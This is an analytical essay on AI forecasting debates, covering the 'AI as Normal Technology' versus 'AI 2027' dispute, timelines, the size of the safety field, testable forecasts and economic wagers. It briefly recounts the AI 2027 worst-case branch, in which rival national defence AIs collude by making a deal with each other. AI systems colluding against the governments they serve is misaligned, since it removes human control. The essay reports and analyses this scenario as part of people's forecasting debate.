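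MacAskill granted that the present is strange in one important respect, since the world economy can't keep growing as it does now. Even at 2% a year, in 10,000 years it would be producing 10<sup>19</sup> times today's total output for every atom in the galaxy. If new technologies decide humanity's fate, the decisive ones are likely to appear during a period of rapid growth. But that period could last for centuries, so he didn't think it singled out our lifetimes. In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) criticized both of MacAskill's arguments and found his definition of "influential" ambiguous.

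By 2025 MacAskill had largely changed his mind. He told 80,000 Hours that he had been informally comparing predictions based on long-run trends continuing, and on our time being nothing special, with predictions based on the causes at work in each case. He thought the second kind had done better on Covid, solar power and AI. He also pointed out that AI investment was rising from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. This makes the next five to ten years unusually likely to bring AGI.

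The comparison is weak evidence because he kept no formal score and successes are easy to remember. He acknowledged that superforecasters mostly didn't share his views. The point about investment is stronger, and it also weakens his old argument for waiting. People in 2200 may be much wiser than we are, but they can't help with an irreversible decision made in 2035. His shift isn't justification drift, since he changed his conclusion along with his reasons.

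### How many people already work on it

Garfinkel considered AI safety and governance better causes than most alternatives, partly because so few people worked on them. He guessed that fewer than a hundred people in the world did so with very long-term effects in mind. He thought that no cause offered a sure way to improve the distant future, but that it was easier to put a minimum on the usefulness of work on nuclear war and pandemics, because nuclear war has nearly happened before.

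That number is out of date. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. About 600 of the 1,100 did technical research, and 500 did other work. The estimate isn't limited to people who care about the distant future, so the growth since 2018 may be less than it seems. The field is still small. More Anthropic employees responded to the company's August 2026 survey than worked in the entire field in 2025, by this estimate.

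Other things being equal, each new recruit adds less as the field grows, because the first people to join usually take the most promising projects. If every doubling of the workforce adds the same benefit, one more person in a field of 1,100 adds about an eleventh as much as one more in a field of 100. But if important decisions about AI are closer than they were in 2018, a new recruit could have more influence despite the field's growth.

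A modest effect can deserve a lot of work if few people are working on it and it is easy to change, just as a very important technology may offer little leverage. MacAskill cites ending smallpox, which didn't reorganize the world economy, as an enormously cost-effective opportunity of the 1970s. But he doubts that donors at the time could have reliably picked it out from the many aid projects that failed.

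Suppose a hospital AI program that suggests drug doses has a fault that kills forty patients a year, and nobody is looking for it. Paul, who still thinks AI is no big deal, spends a year on the problem and has an even chance of fixing it. On average, he saves twenty lives for every year the fault would otherwise have continued. Mira spends the same year trying to prevent a disaster that would kill a million people. Many others are working on it, and she lowers its probability by one in a million, which saves one life on average. If she could lower it by one in ten thousand, she would save a hundred, and Paul would do more good only if the fault would otherwise have continued for more than five years.

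## The dispute between "AI as Normal Technology" and "AI 2027"

Mira's work on preventing an AI disaster would be worth much less if the dangerous systems were fifty years away, or if governments had plenty of time to react to them. The best-known public argument about these two questions began in April 2025, when two groups published the long essays *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" two weeks apart. Neither essay was a response to the other, but readers soon treated them as opposite views of how big a deal AI is.

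### The two theses

*AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Scott Alexander and others. They expect AI systems to take over the work of AI researchers and design better systems, which then design still better ones, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, expects the loop to begin within 2 to 10 years and to produce AI so capable that today's arguments about what AI can't do will no longer matter. In the scenario's worst branch, China and the United States each rely on an AI to defend them against the other, and the two AIs make a deal with each other.

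The year in the title was earlier than the team's best guesses. When they published the scenario, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were both 2031.

The scenario in "AI 2027" needs only a few early adopters. AI companies have to use AI for their own research, and politicians and armed forces have to rely on it. Hospitals and law firms could lag in adopting AI for decades without changing the scenario much.

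Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the idea that AI is "akin to a separate species". They call AI normal to deny that it needs its own theory of history, and they count electricity and the internet as normal too. Their theory describes the steps between a capability and its effects: researchers find a method, companies turn it into products, individuals try them, and organizations and laws adapt. Narayanan illustrated the last step in a July 2026 conference keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators, which didn't work well. It took them 40 years to learn to rearrange the whole factory around power they could take wherever they needed it. He expects adaptation to AI to take decades as well, and thinks it has hardly begun even in software engineering.

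Narayanan and Kapoor say that their claim that AI is normal technology is a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat AI. One of these can be wrong while another is right. If hospitals let AI prescribe drugs unsupervised in 2030, that would count against the prediction, but the advice to keep doctors in charge might still be good.

The combination frustrated the other side, who kept asking what the world would look like in 2035 or 2045. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people's choices could lead to radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*, and that detailed scenarios make sense only to people who already share the other side's worldview. That is reasonable as a claim about politics, but it makes their prediction harder to check. Alexander and his colleagues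 could only guess that the "normal" period might last 50 to 100 years, by analogy with the gap between industrialization and electrification.

### The quarrel over "normal"

Some readers took "normal" to mean minor. Others misread the essay after GPT-5, released in 2025, disappointed many people who had expected a leap in capability. Interest in the essay surged, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought was strange because they had never predicted that capabilities would stall. Whether a new model is disappointing or impressive is not evidence for or against their view.

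Narayanan and Kapoor admit that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they doubted that it would convey what they were arguing against. They deliberately wrote "Normal Technology" rather than "a Normal Technology" because they wanted people to treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, not to sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones.

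A technology can be "normal" in this sense and still cause many problems. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, lists problems that Narayanan and Kapoor regard as normal for a new technology, including financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs, arms races and an early period of poor safety like those in American coal mining and meatpacking. A reader could expect all of these from AI and still agree completely with Narayanan and Kapoor.

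Some critics think the name is wrong. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that Narayanan expects AI to take over larger and larger parts of people's jobs, which its author considers highly abnormal. The two agree on the forecast, so this part of the dispute is only about the word "normal". But the author would also regard human-like machine minds as conscious, and compares creating them to living alongside another human-like species, which people haven't done since the Neanderthals died out. This second disagreement is about what such machines would be, so changing the title wouldn't settle it.

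Another critical essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market in 2035. But it argues that the more important question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. Both sides could be right here, because they are answering different questions.

theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the whole debate to whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, only better. If it will, no jobs will be left for people, and if it won't, some will. This leaves out control. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, but they expect people to keep the work of supervising AI and deciding what to use it for. A country can decide that only a person may sentence a criminal, however well a machine could do it.

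The legal scholar who reviewed the essay for Jotwell likes the label because people will misread it, predicting "constructive misinterpretation" and comparing the phrase to "surveillance capitalism", another slogan that brought an academic argument to a wide audience. The puzzling title probably did help the essay spread. The drawback, as the GPT-5 episode shows, is that some of the new supporters agreed with a claim the essay had never made.

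### Talking past each other

Alexander and his colleagues replied to the essay in 2025, disputing six of its theses. Two of these were that AI will diffuse slowly and that people can control it without first solving alignment, the problem of getting AI to share its makers' aims. Narayanan and Kapoor found the reply sincere but thought it "mostly talks past us", and declined to answer it point by point.

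They had some grounds for this. Alexander considers self-improvement the central question and was surprised that they hardly discussed it, but they think the main obstacles lie outside AI systems, so a better design can't remove them. On the other hand, *AI as Normal Technology* leaves out military AI, although the armed forces are one of the three groups of adopters that matter most in *AI 2027*.

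The two sides also disagreed about how doctors were already using AI. Alexander's team cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and argued that the boldest users set the pace of adoption while hospitals are still deliberating. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Much of the other use was for tasks such as transcribing notes. Doctors reported their own use in both surveys, so the difference must come from the samples or the wording. It is hard to agree on how fast AI will spread when "using AI" can mean either dictating a letter or choosing a treatment.

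Their argument about forecasting went wrong in a different way, over what counts as human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, because much of what decides an election is unpredictable for anyone. Alexander replied that there is no reason evolution on the African savanna would have made people the best possible forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor use "human ability" to mean what people can do with training and tools, including AI, so they don't think biology sets the limit.

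That answers Alexander's point about evolution, but it creates a problem for their prediction. If the human team can use the latest AI, the AI is competing against itself plus some people, so it would be surprising if the AI alone won by much. The original essay allowed the team only "simple automated tools". The prediction is informative only if everyone keeps to that restriction.

Alexander and his colleagues still called Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies", because they supported many of the same policies.

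### The workshop and the joint essay

In July 2025 Larsen, Kapoor and the AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop hosted by CSET, a research centre in Washington. They looked for a strong disagreement between the two sides about the near term, and were all surprised that they could not find one. Carlini then drafted the joint essay that Asterisk published in November 2025.

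Both sides agree in the essay that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet, but they disagree about strong AGI. The *AI 2027* side accepts that AI is a normal technology until it gets close to strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, "things would not be normal at all" and their framework will have failed. These concessions make the dispute much clearer than the two sides' earlier use of the word "normal" did.

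They also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They expected the world in early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently. *AI 2027* agreed "only barely". The median dates for strong AGI had moved to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland.

Those dates help explain why the workshop failed. People who expect a revolution in 2033 and people who expect none in their lifetimes can make the same predictions about 2027. The essay's wording also helps explain it, because it doesn't commit any of them to a probability. All of them thought it "possible" that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat human experts on every major test AI companies were then using, and none of them would be "that surprised" if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

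The two sides agree more definitely on policy. Both want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Both oppose giving current AI autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They also want governments to watch for a company that automates its own research in secret, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would lead to superintelligence.

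### Where the bottlenecks are

The longer-term disagreement is about what holds AI back. In *AI 2027*, the main limits are how well AI systems reason, learn and do research, and once those abilities improve enough, AI can help to overcome the other limits. Narayanan and Kapoor think many of the main limits are outside AI systems, because AI needs experience that only real use can provide, and laws, institutions and habits have to change.

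The two sides disagree about why self-driving cars took so long to develop. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it took more than two decades because each improvement required more driving on real roads, and safety limited how fast companies could expand that driving. Alexander and his colleagues reply that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. They conclude that development was slow because AI learns inefficiently from data, and they expect its efficiency to improve.

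One of their readers, who had taught adults to ride bicycles and motorcycles, doubted that people are simply efficient learners. Beginners steer a motorcycle correctly through a corner even though the movements are counterintuitive and no one has explained them. The reader suggested that people may be applying skills they already have to a new machine. If so, a teenager's learning speed doesn't show how fast a system without those skills could learn.

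Medical research is a better example for Narayanan and Kapoor. Narayanan notes that clinical trials often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. *AI 2027* argues that superintelligent AI could persuade officials to loosen regulations, which might shorten the process considerably. But a trial that measures five-year survival would still take at least five years, unless AI could predict the result well enough that regulators no longer required the trial.

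Whether anyone can build strong AGI *in the lab* depends partly on how the term is defined. Narayanan and Kapoor treat strong AGI as a property of a system together with its environment. By that definition, a program that could learn any lawyer's job might not qualify while it sat unused on a company's computers. *AI 2027* would probably count it as strong AGI even then.

If both sides stop using the term, as Chalmers recommends, they still disagree about whether a company could use only its own computers, and data that people have already produced, to train an AI that then learns an unfamiliar profession as quickly as a gifted person. *AI 2027* says this is possible, and more likely than not within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor think the training would need a long period of feedback from the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

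### The joint forecasts after a year

The forecast about science has proved the least accurate. Both sides had expected AI to be unable to discover new science *independently* even in early 2029. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that on 8 September 2026, less than a year after the joint essay, mathematicians at OpenAI announced that 10,000 autonomous AI agents under their direction had solved one of the seven problems. The agents found that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up".

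Whether the forecast has already failed depends on how we read that adverb. People chose the problem and directed the agents. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster insists that the key ideas came from two other mathematicians, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba. If an independent discovery must owe nothing essential to recent human work, this wasn't one. But hardly any human mathematician would meet that standard, since nearly all of them build on their colleagues' ideas. By the standard we apply to a researcher who takes on a known problem and solves it, the agents did independent work.

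One could also object that mathematics isn't science, or that a proof adds little to science until people understand it. Narayanan argues for something like the second view when he says that human understanding is central to why people do science. The joint forecast contains neither qualification. It seems fair to say that the forecast has failed for mathematics, but this result doesn't settle it for laboratory science.

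The result is some evidence against another of Narayanan's claims. In July he said that AI seemed to be "nowhere close" to the sudden insights of great scientists, who find surprising links between unrelated fields, though he allowed for exceptions in narrow areas. Two months later AI had solved a famous problem, but the proof extended an existing approach, so his claim about surprising links may still hold. He had also said that AI does best at tasks whose results are easy to verify, and a proof is an extreme example.

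Fast progress in mathematics does little to settle where the bottlenecks are. Mathematicians need no patients, permits or factories, so Narayanan and Kapoor's external limits matter least in their field. The progress shows that AI systems are quickly overcoming their internal limits, but not how soon hospitals will change.

The joint essay also said that before strong AGI, AI would not operate autonomously for long periods. That looks doubtful now that AI agents carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. Either this expectation was wrong, or strong AGI is closer than the essay assumed.

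The expectation in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI would remain unreliable has done better. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan illustrates the difference with an AI agent that scores 70%. A company can safely give the agent the tasks it can do if it always succeeds at the same 70%, but somebody has to check all its work if it fails unpredictably 30% of the time on every task.

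Employment has also mostly matched the joint forecast. Thompson noted in May 2026 that unemployment was still under 5%, and that employment and pay had risen for radiologists, whom AI had seemed likely to replace. Narayanan adds that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software engineers' work, so faster coding leaves them plenty to do. Both sides expected this before strong AGI, so it doesn't favour either.

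*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), a self-assessment of the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates that AI has progressed at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. It judges that the scenario correctly predicted automated coding in early 2026. The scenario wrongly predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by the middle of the year, and it overestimated how prominent AI would be in public opinion, at least on the survey measure it used.

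These misses resemble those in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call the essay's technical predictions "eerily accurate", but its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo conceded. Although two scenarios are a small sample, they support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that capabilities are easier to predict than what people will do with them.

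### How both sides have moved

AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, first pushed its forecast dates back and then brought them forward. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has reached this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

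In the August update they published a simple way to estimate the date. They take the uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, subtract one, and assume the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The remainder must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the date in spring 2028.

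The starting uplift is uncertain. A study by METR found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff reported about 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the date by only a year. A doubling time of ten months instead of five would delay it to early 2030. The evidence for five months comes largely from employees' impressions of their own speed.

The dates in "AI 2027" also assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect regulation to delay the use of AI and think it often should. If governments held AI back and 2035 looked fairly ordinary, both sides could say events had not refuted them.

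Narayanan has changed his position too, though he presents his framework as unchanged. In September 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that it would hold even if AI began to improve itself, and conceded only in a footnote that self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. They thought the field was nowhere close to self-improvement. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan made the exception part of his main claim, defending the framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as one caused by self-improvement. He also described self-improvement as achievable in the lab.

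He doesn't worry much about self-improvement. The term could mean a program that tries thousands of small adjustments and keeps the ones that help, which researchers have had for years, or it could mean replacing the creativity of the world's entire AI research community. He expects the near-term kind to make AI faster and cheaper, but denies that it would automatically produce human-like AI, superintelligence or an economic transformation.

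He also now describes AI as transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution", whereas the essay's opening compared it with electricity and the internet. This is probably not a new forecast, since he says the essay had already acknowledged that scale. But people already confuse these two scales of change when they call AI transformative.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind more openly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He bases his forecast for AI research on AI's progress in fields where results are easy to verify, such as mathematics.

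Narayanan would dispute that step. Part of AI research is like mathematics in that a computer can check the results, such as whether a new training method lowers the error rate. But nobody has an equally good test of whether a research question was worth asking. His team is now giving AI agents a few thousand dollars each and research problems from finished but unpublished papers. The people who spent months on those problems can then judge the agents' work. The results should be better evidence on this point than another proof.

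### Erdil's probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor warned that a middle ground between the two worldviews is hard to find, because anyone who mixes pieces of both may contradict themselves. The researcher Ege Erdil avoids this by giving probabilities. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a November 2026 debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

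These views are consistent, because Erdil thinks that something like *AI 2027* may well happen but that a slower path is more likely. His position falls between the two sides but is closer to *AI 2027*. He gives full automation by 2040 an even chance, which is very hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people will still be better than AI at many jobs in 2075.

Erdil's 20% probability is odds of one to four, so evidence four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't would raise that probability to 50% and close the gap. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their difference was not huge, and that society needs a plan at either probability. They disagreed about how well AI that vastly outnumbers and outthinks people would treat them, and about whether the fairly pleasant behaviour of today's systems is much of a guide to this.

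Kokotajlo's figure also means that he no longer accepts part of the joint essay. In November 2025 he agreed, but only barely, that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later he thought AI would more likely than not surpass every human expert by then. The participants in the 2025 workshop would now easily find a near-term disagreement.

Some of the disagreement can be tested soon. For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If the year ends with such robots but no superintelligence, Erdil's forecast for 2027 will have been more accurate, but Kokotajlo's forecast of an intelligence explosion before 2029 could still come true in 2028.

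## How to state the claim so that it can be tested

Erdil and Kokotajlo have each named events and a year, so they can learn something from what happens in 2027. Most people who argue about AI say only that it "could" transform the economy or that disaster is "a real possibility", and almost nothing that happens can prove them wrong.

### A serious possibility

In March 1951 American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later a senior State Department planner asked one of them, Sherman Kent, what odds they had meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that his own estimate was about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the planner, who had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording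 with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He began to wonder how many of the office's 28 earlier estimates had the same flaw.

Kent proposed giving the common phrases fixed meanings. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, "probable" about 75%, "probably not" about 30% and "almost certainly not" about 7%, each with a margin of 5 to 12 points. He reserved "possible" for events that nobody could rule out but whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted writers never to add an adjective to it. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought this gave language a bogus precision. Kent disagreed, but conceded that many readers were poets too and would miss a precise meaning however carefully he expressed it. A survey in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other phrases.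 Writing "75%" avoids the problem, but it may sound more confident than the writer feels.

Hardly any of the experts whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock consulted about the Soviet Union in the 1980s had foreseen Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. Yet afterwards both liberals and conservatives explained why the reforms fitted what they had always believed. Tetlock therefore asked experts for numerical probabilities of events that would clearly either happen or not happen by a set date. Over two decades he compared tens of thousands of their answers with what happened.

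Forecasters usually grade such answers with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If Mira gives an event 80%, Paul gives it 30%, and it happens, she scores 0.04 and he scores 0.49. Somebody who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. One question is weak evidence of skill, since even a good forecaster's 20% events happen a fifth of the time, but over a hundred questions the scores start to show who is well informed.

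### Five claims instead of one

A testable claim needs a quantity, a threshold, a date, any condition under which the forecast applies, a probability and a rule for settling it. The table lists these for five things people mean by "AI is a big deal". Other thresholds would be just as reasonable, and the probabilities are Mira's, made up for illustration.

| Claim | Quantity and threshold | Date | Condition | Probability | How to settle it |
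|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Call-centre employment worldwide is at least 25% below its 2023 peak | End of 2031 | Other office employment has fallen by less than 5% | 60% | Revelio Labs' first figures for the last quarter of 2031 |
| An effect as large as electricity's | American output per hour has grown by at least 2.5% a year on average since 2026 | End of 2046 | Businesses may legally use AI for most work | 35% | Official figures, and a panel of economists to judge whether AI caused most of the rise above 1.5% |
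| Explosive growth | World output in some year is at least 30% above its highest level in any earlier year | End of 2040 | None | 2% | World Bank figures |
| Catastrophe | At least ten million people have died within five years in an event that would not have happened without AI | End of 2040 | No treaty has stopped companies from training more capable AI | 3% | A majority of three judges whom both sides choose now |
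| Leverage | Hospitals whose AI dosing software outsiders audit make at least 20% fewer dangerous errors, and still do so five years after the audits end | End of 2034 | A funder pays for audits in 100 of 200 hospitals, chosen at random | 55% | A statistician who compares the records without knowing which hospitals had audits |

Mira thinks the claims about disruption and leverage are probably true, doubts the one about electricity, and thinks explosive growth very unlikely. These views are consistent because call centres can shrink while the economy grows at its usual pace, and an audit can catch bad software whether or not AI changes anything else. Paul might instead expect explosive growth and doubt that audits do any good.

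Some combinations of probabilities conflict. A single year of 30% growth raises a twenty-year average by more than a percentage point. So someone who gives explosive growth a 30% chance but the electricity-sized effect only 10% has probably made a mistake, unless they expect the boom to happen outside the United States or to end in a collapse.

If a forecast's condition fails, the forecast is void rather than wrong. For example, in a deep recession that destroyed office jobs of every kind, an empty call centre would be weak evidence about AI. Stating the condition in advance also shows how much a forecast leaves out. The dates in *AI 2027* assume that no government slows AI down, so readers need to know how likely that is before they can plan around the dates.

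### A misreported 23%

Even professional forecasters can lose track of which claim they are testing. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI does years of research in days or weeks. The institute had not asked its panel for that number. Yarrow Bouchard, who wrote *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, noticed the problem, and the blogger titotal worked out what had gone wrong. Three questions had become confused:

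- How likely is it that progress will be rapid? The main text of the report implied this one.
- How likely is it that in 2030 more panellists will choose "rapid" than "moderate" or "slow"? This is roughly how a footnote described the question.
- What percentage of panellists will choose "rapid" in 2030? This is what the institute had asked.

They sound alike, but a careful person would answer them differently. Suppose an expert thinks that progress has a 23% chance of being rapid. The expert also thinks that the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if it isn't. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

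0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.207 + 0.154 ≈ 0.36

This expert should answer 23% to the question about progress and 36% to the question about the panel's choice. The answers would differ even if the panel weren't biased towards "rapid". If it had a 10% chance of being wrong in either direction, the expert should answer 28% to the second question.

The question about percentages requires another calculation, which hardly anyone filling in a long survey would do. In titotal's example, 49 of 57 panellists would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and 13 would if it weren't. Weighting these numbers by the probabilities of the two outcomes, 23% and 77%, gives about 21 people, or 37%, close to titotal's own figure of 35%. The institute scores forecasts by squared error, which makes 37% the best answer. If it scored them by the size of the error, the best answer would be about 20%.

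We can also work backwards from an answer of 23%. Suppose a panellist with the same views about the panel's reliability gave that answer to the question about its most common choice. If p is their own probability of rapid progress, then 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.23, and p is only about 4%. On the question about percentages, the same answer would imply a probability close to zero, because 13 of 57 is already 23%. The published figure could therefore reflect very different beliefs, depending on which question people thought they were answering. At least one respondent, a superforecaster, said he had misread the question. The description of the scenarios was three and a half pages long, with no reminder of the question at the end.

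Bouchard compares this to an election. If a candidate is forecast to get 55% of the vote, we still don't know their chance of winning, which might be 70% or 90%.

The institute chose its roundabout wording so that it could score the forecasts. In 2030 people may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes. The economist Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, also argued that the question separates a person's own bias from what the experts will conclude. Someone who would call any future "rapid" can still forecast sensibly what their colleagues will say. titotal replies that a single answer can't separate a forecaster's view of progress from their view of how the panel will vote. A forecaster who says 50% may think that rapid progress has an even chance of happening and that the panel will judge it correctly, or may think that the panel will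 choose at random whatever happens.

The institute then corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Karger said the error did not much affect the main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that was fair but pointed out that only a handful of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and that people tend to quote such a figure on its own.

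Bouchard also objected that "slow", the lowest scenario offered to the panel, still assumes substantial progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Panellists who expected less might have taken "slow" as a starting point and guessed too high. A member of the institute's team answered that "best matching" covers futures slower than "slow", and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

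Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching the slow scenario's abilities by the end of 2030 well below 0.1%. That now looks much too low for the software, because AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems in the slow scenario, and the Navier–Stokes proof already goes beyond that. The scenario's robots are a better reason for doubt. But the worry about wording doesn't depend on Bouchard's forecast. In an earlier survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. The institute could test whether the missing option mattered by giving half the panel a fourth scenario in which AI barely improves.

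### A forecast that events have settled

Murphy and colleagues also asked the panel how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics, or substantially help solve one. The median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. It happened in 2026, with the Navier–Stokes proof.

Because the question had a date and a definite event, we can score the answers. The 20% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64, much worse than a coin toss, and the 60% forecast gets 0.16. The most optimistic quarter of the experts had put the chance by 2040 at 81% or more, and the most pessimistic quarter at 30% or less. The result was therefore at least 2.7 times as likely on the optimists' view as on the pessimists', which is a modest reason to give the optimists more weight next time. The result is also the second sign, after the panel's forecast about long software tasks, that its members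 underestimated how fast AI was improving, though it doesn't prove that the panel is badly calibrated.

The words "substantially help" were useful because they leave much less room for argument than "independently" did in the joint essay's forecast about science. AI that contributed half the work would still have helped substantially. If the institute had asked whether "AI will revolutionize mathematics", experts on both sides could still defend their answers.

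### Wagers on the economy

People who bet have to agree on terms, so a wager can show how well a vague claim survives translation into numbers. In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer, a sceptic about AI, offered the blogger Scott Alexander $5,000 that the American economy would still be "normal" three years later. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists his 17 conditions, all of which must hold on 14 February 2029 for deBoer to win. Among them are:

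- Unemployment is no higher than 18%.
- GDP, after inflation, is between 30% below and 35% above its level in February 2026.
- Output per hour has not grown by more than 8% in any year, or 20% over the three years.
- No occupational category used by the Bureau of Labor Statistics has lost half its jobs.

Most of these limits are extremely wide. The GDP condition, for example, would allow growth of 10% a year for three years, which few economists would call normal. But that condition hardly matters, because the productivity limit is much tighter. GDP could rise by 35% without exceeding the productivity limit only if Americans worked about an eighth more hours.

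The condition about occupations depends on what "category" means. Losing half the jobs in a broad group such as office work in three years would be a disaster, but if the word also covers small occupations such as interpreters and translators, deBoer could lose because of a change that most people never noticed. The commenter zeshen sides with deBoer on every condition except this one. Traders on Manifold, where people bet play money on forecasts, also gave it only a 71% chance of holding, compared with 78% for productivity and about 85% for several others.

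Satisfying 17 conditions at once is also harder than it looks. If each had a 97% chance of holding, independently of the others, deBoer would have only a 60% chance of winning. Traders priced the whole bet at 61%. The conditions aren't really independent, since one crash could break several together, but a 39% chance that deBoer loses still doesn't mean a 39% chance that AI transforms the economy, because he could also lose to a pandemic. In a comment on Kling's blog, deBoer pointed out that unemployment had reached 15% only a few years earlier for reasons unrelated to AI, and said he had found it difficult to set limits that no other catastrophe would break.

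Alexander declined the three-year version. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes his reply that his median date for AGI was in the early 2030s and that large economic effects might take a few more years, so he would make the same bet for 2036. In *My AI Opinions* in June, Alexander (2026) defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and put the chance at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A normal economy in 2029 would fit those numbers well, so deBoer could win the original bet without giving Alexander much reason to change his mind. A good date for a bet is one by which the two sides expect different outcomes. The economist Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, gives deBoer about a 60% chance of winning but rejects his scepticism, because he expects many or all of the limits to be overcome within six or eight years.

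Another group did agree on terms. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records that in August MacAskill and two partners staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, in some quarter before 2034, inflation-adjusted American GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest quarterly level it had reached by a year earlier.

Comparing with the previous peak excludes rebounds. If output fell from 100 to 80 in a crisis and climbed back to 95 a year later, it would have grown by almost 19%, but MacAskill's side would not win the bet. The parties also named the official data series and agreed that "per person" means per human, even if statisticians one day count AI systems as part of the population. If reported growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for the government's third estimate, and later revisions won't change the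 result. They haven't yet chosen an arbiter to settle disputes, which is the main gap in the terms.

The stakes imply a break-even probability of 60 ÷ (60 + 240), or 20%. The bet therefore shows only whether each person puts the chance of growth that fast above 20% (MacAskill's side) or below it (Moll's). Even that assumes money is equally useful in both futures, which may be false if AI makes nearly everyone rich. The title calls 15% growth "explosive", but Davidson's threshold was 30%, so people on either side could still disagree about explosive growth in his sense after MacAskill had won.

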